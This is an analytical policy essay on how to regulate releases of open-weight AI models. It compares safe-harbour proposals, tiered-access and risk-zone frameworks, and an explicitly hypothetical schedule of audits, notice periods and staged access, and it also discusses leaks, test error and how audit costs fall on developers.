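Of the rival designs, only this one would directly produce more open models, and the laboratories could meet much of their obligation with older models that add little danger. But a company that relied on the protection would badly want its models to pass, and so would a government eager to compete with China. The evaluators would need to be free to fail a model without the company losing its protection. The trade would not bind a laboratory that never asked for the safe harbour, and it would not cover those who modify or host models.

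Its prospects are also poor. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Manhattan Institute's version is narrower, covering cooperation on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. But an administration that suspects the companies of shutting out competitors may not care about the difference.

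The proposal would not protect developers from lawsuits over misuse. A separate safe harbour could protect those who pass a published test, which would reward testing and make its legal benefits predictable. The Institute for Security and Technology opposes a blanket safe harbour because it sees liability for severe harm as the backstop for the other rules. A narrow safe harbour could apply only to the dangers the test covered, and only if the developer had disclosed everything it knew.

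### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues start from an inconsistency between two releases in 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an R1 update that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. No common rule required anyone to check whether the update was as dangerous as Opus 4, and the benchmark scores do not prove that it was.

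Under the tiered approach of Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, most models could remain open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as approved scientists use the medical records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would have to keep the model private. Developers would pay to run these access programmes, which need continuing staff and monitoring. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the three authors argue that restraint also protects openness, since one serious misuse could turn the public against it altogether.

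Tse and colleagues give a fuller method for choosing the tier. Their framework considers four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, for what purposes and under whose supervision. Publishing the weights makes this almost impossible to predict.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to the original developer.
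- Enabling capability: what the model makes possible after such a group has fine-tuned it, especially at the steps where an attacker would otherwise get stuck.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A model's capability, reach and ease of adaptation determine how much danger its release creates, and the strength of society's defences determines how much danger society can absorb. A release is too risky when the danger exceeds what society can absorb, so a model that is too risky to release this year could become acceptable after defences improve.

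The result places the model in one of three zones. A green model is acceptable even in its worst modified form, and the developer can publish it with ordinary documentation and a way to receive reports of problems. A yellow model is tolerable only if the developer and the platforms take extra precautions, so the developer limits access to vetted researchers, approved users or a hosted service. A red model exceeds a risk limit, for example by giving substantial help with a biological attack, and the developer suspends its release until a new evaluation.

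The framework's best feature is that it includes resilience, because tests of the model alone cannot show whether hospitals will have installed their updates. Resilience is also the hardest part to apply, because published weights reach every country at once, and a release that Singapore could absorb might do serious damage in a country with weaker defences. A developer that considered only its home market would therefore choose too generous a zone. The framework also sets no numerical limits and relies on an overall judgement, which lets assessors use all the evidence but makes it hard to challenge a developer that judges its own model green.

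### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is a hypothetical example of how duties could rise with capability, reach and ease of adaptation. No government or company has proposed it, and its dollar figures and time limits are invented.

Adding up scores for capability, reach and ease of adaptation, though the simplest way to combine them, would place stricter duties on some less dangerous models. If each scale ran from 0 to 3, a model that could help start a pandemic might score 3 for capability, 1 for reach because ten laboratories hold it, and 1 for ease because adapting it is expensive, a total of 5. A small public model that people can easily retrain to write insults might score 1, 3 and 3, a total of 7, so its developer would face the stricter duties.

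The schedule instead starts with capability, because nothing else matters much if the model cannot help with serious harm. High training compute, a high benchmark score or specific evidence of danger triggers a worst-case evaluation. Models with none of these count as low. For the rest, the evaluation assigns one of three levels according to what a team with several million dollars can make the model do:

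- Low: it adds little to what people could do with textbooks and a search engine.
- Serious: it could substantially help with attacks whose causes defenders can mostly repair within months, such as break-ins through software flaws.
- Extreme: it could substantially help someone cause mass deaths before a defence was ready.

| Capability | Weights stay with the developer | Up to 20 vetted holders | Anyone can download |
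|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short documentation | Short documentation | Short documentation and a standard automated test |
| Serious | Monitoring and incident reports | Notice to the authorities, and an audit of each holder's security | Outside audit, 30 days' notice and staged access |
| Extreme | Outside audit, notice, identity checks and strict security | Only for work that needs the file, with yearly renewal | No release |

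A gated download that thousands of people can get belongs in the last column, whatever its licence requires.

Ease of adaptation determines how long staged access lasts for a serious model. If a skilled team can bring out the dangerous ability for less than $10,000, defenders get six months with a monitored version before the public gets the weights. If it costs between $10,000 and $1 million, they get three months. Above $1 million, the 30-day notice period is enough. Developers who make their models harder to adapt can therefore publish sooner, which gives them a commercial reason to work on safeguards.

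Duties for an extreme model are not reduced in this way, because attacks become cheaper over time and a single success could be catastrophic. But if filtering has kept out dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that the well-funded team cannot restore it, the model does not reach the extreme level.

The developer of a serious model can skip the waiting period if people can already download an equally dangerous model that is just as cheap to run and adapt. The developer still has to test its own model and notify the authorities, and public institutes would track the total increase in danger.

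### Four releases under the schedule

A student fine-tunes a small public model to write letters in Welsh and posts the result. The student names the original model, describes the changes and runs the platform's free automated test, which might take an hour. The student doesn't need an audit or permission. If the original were a serious model, the student would do the same, and the platform would display the original's risk level on the new page.

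Suppose a developer wants to share a new frontier model with 20 vetted laboratories. Its worst-case evaluation shows that a skilled team could spend $2,000 to bring out serious hacking ability, well beyond that of any downloadable model. The developer gives the authorities the test results and a list of the laboratories, and an auditor checks how each laboratory will store the weights. The laboratories agree to report leaks and not to pass on the weights or any derivative. If the model had extreme biological ability, most of the researchers would have to use it on the developer's machines.

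The developer must get an outside audit of the model and the tests before publishing the same weights worldwide. Because adaptation costs only $2,000, it must also give defenders six months of monitored access to repair what they can, after which it may publish. It may not publish the extreme version, but it could apply again if defences improved.

Some weeks after publication, a download platform finds a derivative of the hacking model with its refusals removed. The developer had tested the model on the assumption that such a version would appear, so its existence does not mean the release decision was wrong. The platform should still remove it as long as the original remains ahead of other downloadable models. It should also tell the developer and a public institute. A derivative of the Welsh model with its refusals removed could stay online with a clear label.

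| Duty | Student's model | 20 laboratories | Worldwide release | Altered derivative on a platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Original model, changes, test result | Known dangers and storage terms | Known dangers and a summary of the tests | Original model and missing safeguards, if the file stays up |
| Worst-case tests | None | Before any copy leaves the developer | Same results, if the model has not changed | Original's results, unless the modifier added new skills |
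| Outside audit | None | Of the laboratories' security | Of the model and its tests | None |
| Notice to authorities | None | Before sharing | 30 days before publication | When the platform finds the file |
| Staged access | None | The sharing is itself a stage | Six months | Platform holds a suspicious file until someone checks it |
| Refusal | No | Only for most uses of an extreme model | For an extreme model | Removal while the original is ahead of other open models |

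The platform's duties are the hardest to carry out. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content rules. A platform should therefore face penalties for ignoring credible reports or skipping reasonable checks, but not for every file it misses.

### A leak and an outdated test

If one of the 20 laboratories leaks the hacking model two months into the programme, the model's reach jumps from 20 holders to everyone, and the developer no longer has time to complete the duties in the last column. The schedule works only if the developer prepared for a leak before sharing the model, with a list of defenders to alert, a hosted version they can use at once, and contacts at the platforms that could slow the spread.

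The leak also exposes a loophole, because the developer could argue that an equally capable model is already available and publish officially without waiting. The developer would be partly right, since attackers have the weights and honest users may not. But if regulators accepted this argument, a developer that wanted an early release would have less reason to guard its copies. Official publication should therefore wait until investigators have established how the leak happened, while defenders get hosted access immediately. There is no good response to a leak of an extreme model, which is the main reason to let so few copies leave the developer.

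A model can also become dangerous without anybody changing its weights. Suppose the serious level begins at a score of 60 and a model scores 50 on release, with the best tools then available. If better search and laboratory software adds four points a year, the model will reach 60 after

*(60 − 50) ÷ 4 = 2.5 years*

The developer should publish, with the weights, an estimate of roughly how long defenders have to prepare. Public institutes should re-test the most widely used models every year, because developers can't be relied on to keep checking old ones. When a model crosses the threshold for these duties, platforms can add warnings and remove the most harmful derivatives. A developer that followed the rules and disclosed what it knew should not be penalized for techniques invented after the release.

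Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or release method. This is sensible for new versions, but it does not help with a released model file that stays the same while other people's tools improve.

### Just below the line

Developers near a threshold will try to stay under it. The schedule's other triggers can still apply to a developer who stops training just short of a compute limit. Avoiding the capability threshold is harder, because the developer would have to make the model less dangerous or find a favourable test.

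Random error in the test provides another way through. Suppose scores vary from one run to the next with a standard error of 2 points. A model whose true score is 61, one point above the serious threshold, will still score below 60 about 31% of the time. If the developer can take the test three times and submit the best result, its chance of escaping rises to

*1 − (1 − 0.31)³ ≈ 67%*

Every run should therefore count, including those the developer ordered privately.

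The regulator can also add a safety margin. If it treats any score above 56.7 as serious, the chance of missing the model at 61 falls to about 2%. However, the chance that a harmless model with a true score of 55 triggers the stricter duties rises from less than 1% to 20%, which would burden honest developers and their users.

### Who pays for the tests

A fixed audit fee burdens small developers most. A $500,000 audit would add 0.25% to the expenses of a company that spent $200 million on a model, but 25% to those of a start-up that spent $2 million improving published weights. The start-up may also earn less from each release, because it cannot charge people who run the weights themselves.

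An open model may lead its competitors for only a few months, so a six-month delay could destroy most of its commercial value even if the audit were free. A closed developer can sell monitored access during the delay. An open developer with enough computers could do the same, but many small companies don't have them.

These effects explain much of the suspicion about motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety entrench the largest companies. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that American start-ups and other businesses that build on open models would bear most of the cost of the limits under discussion on Chinese models, and the frontier laboratories less. The same argument applies to any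 rule that makes good open models scarcer or delays their release.

Exempting all small companies would be a mistake. OpenAI's proposal to exempt start-ups and researchers who work far from the frontier is reasonable, but a small team that improves a frontier model's weights may end up very close to the frontier.

Sharing the cost would be better. If both developers in the example paid 0.5% of what they had spent on their models, the large one would contribute $1 million and the start-up $10,000, which together would cover both audits. A public institute could do the audits or choose the auditor, so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. The start-up would also need a firm date for its result, and perhaps free computing power to run the monitored version.

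The institute must have enough staff to meet its deadlines. RAND's survey found 37 families of open-weight models, or about 28 a year. Two audit teams that needed six weeks per family could handle only 17 a year, so the other 11 would be delayed or released untested. Quick screening would remove many families from the queue. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, while there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Auditing open models would add to that workload because there are more capable modifiers than frontier laboratories.

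Testing could also become cheaper. Mougán and colleagues want researchers to record how informative each evaluation is and how much it costs the developer, so that regulators can choose the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. Until someone publishes such comparisons, developers can exaggerate the burden of testing, and regulators can ignore it.

### What the rival designs would do differently

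All the designs would leave the student almost entirely alone, and most of their disagreement concerns the worldwide release.

| Design | 20 laboratories | Worldwide release of the hacking model | Altered derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only against misuse | No special duty | No special duty | Action after demonstrated harm |
| Same tests for open and closed models | Depends on whether sharing counts as release | Test first; proposals differ on what follows a failure | Removal, if the law bans models that fail |
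| Antitrust trade | Not covered | Independent evaluation, then scheduled release | Not covered |
| Green, yellow and red zones | Suitable for a yellow model | Not while the model is yellow or red | Platform checks and shared warnings |
| Illustrative schedule | Notice and security audits | Allowed after an audit and six months | Removal while the original is ahead |

The schedule is more permissive than the zones in one respect, because it lets the developer publish a serious hacking model after six months. Under the zones, a yellow model could stay restricted indefinitely if society did not become more resilient. The time limit prevents a cautious regulator from imposing a permanent ban, but a hospital that takes a year to install updates would be safer under the zones. If many essential services were that slow, a government using the schedule should fund their repairs during the delay or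 admit that six months is too short.

Under the schedule, developers should keep the weights private for models near a pandemic-level danger. This matches the red zone and the position of Özcan and colleagues. It is stricter than requiring a test that cannot block a release, and much stricter than waiting for demonstrated harm.

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Uplift trials, for example, could test Amodei's fear of an AI-assisted pandemic against the Wilson Center's emphasis on laboratory skill and supplies. Evidence could also show what audits cost, how often they miss dangerous abilities, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from a particular release.

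Other disputes are about who should bear the risk of a mistake, so they would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. When the letter's signatories ask for demonstrated harms before restrictions, they leave more of that risk with potential victims. A safety margin or a waiting period moves it to developers and to the businesses that would have used the model. Those businesses have a real stake, and the Business Software Alliance argues that industries of all kinds benefit from open models, including through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

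It is reasonable to divide the risk differently for each level of harm. With hacking, people can partly repair the damage from either a mistaken delay or a mistaken release, so a short delay with a fixed end is fair to both sides. A pandemic could have millions of victims, including people who never used the model, so the developer should carry the burden of proof.

More accurate tests would leave less risk to divide. Halving the standard error in the earlier example would cut the chance of each mistake to below 1%, even with a margin of the same statistical strength. This would take about four times as many test runs, and it would reduce only random error, so the tests could still miss an attack that nobody thought to try. The extra runs would cost money, but they would benefit both the start-up waiting for permission and the hospital waiting for a repair.
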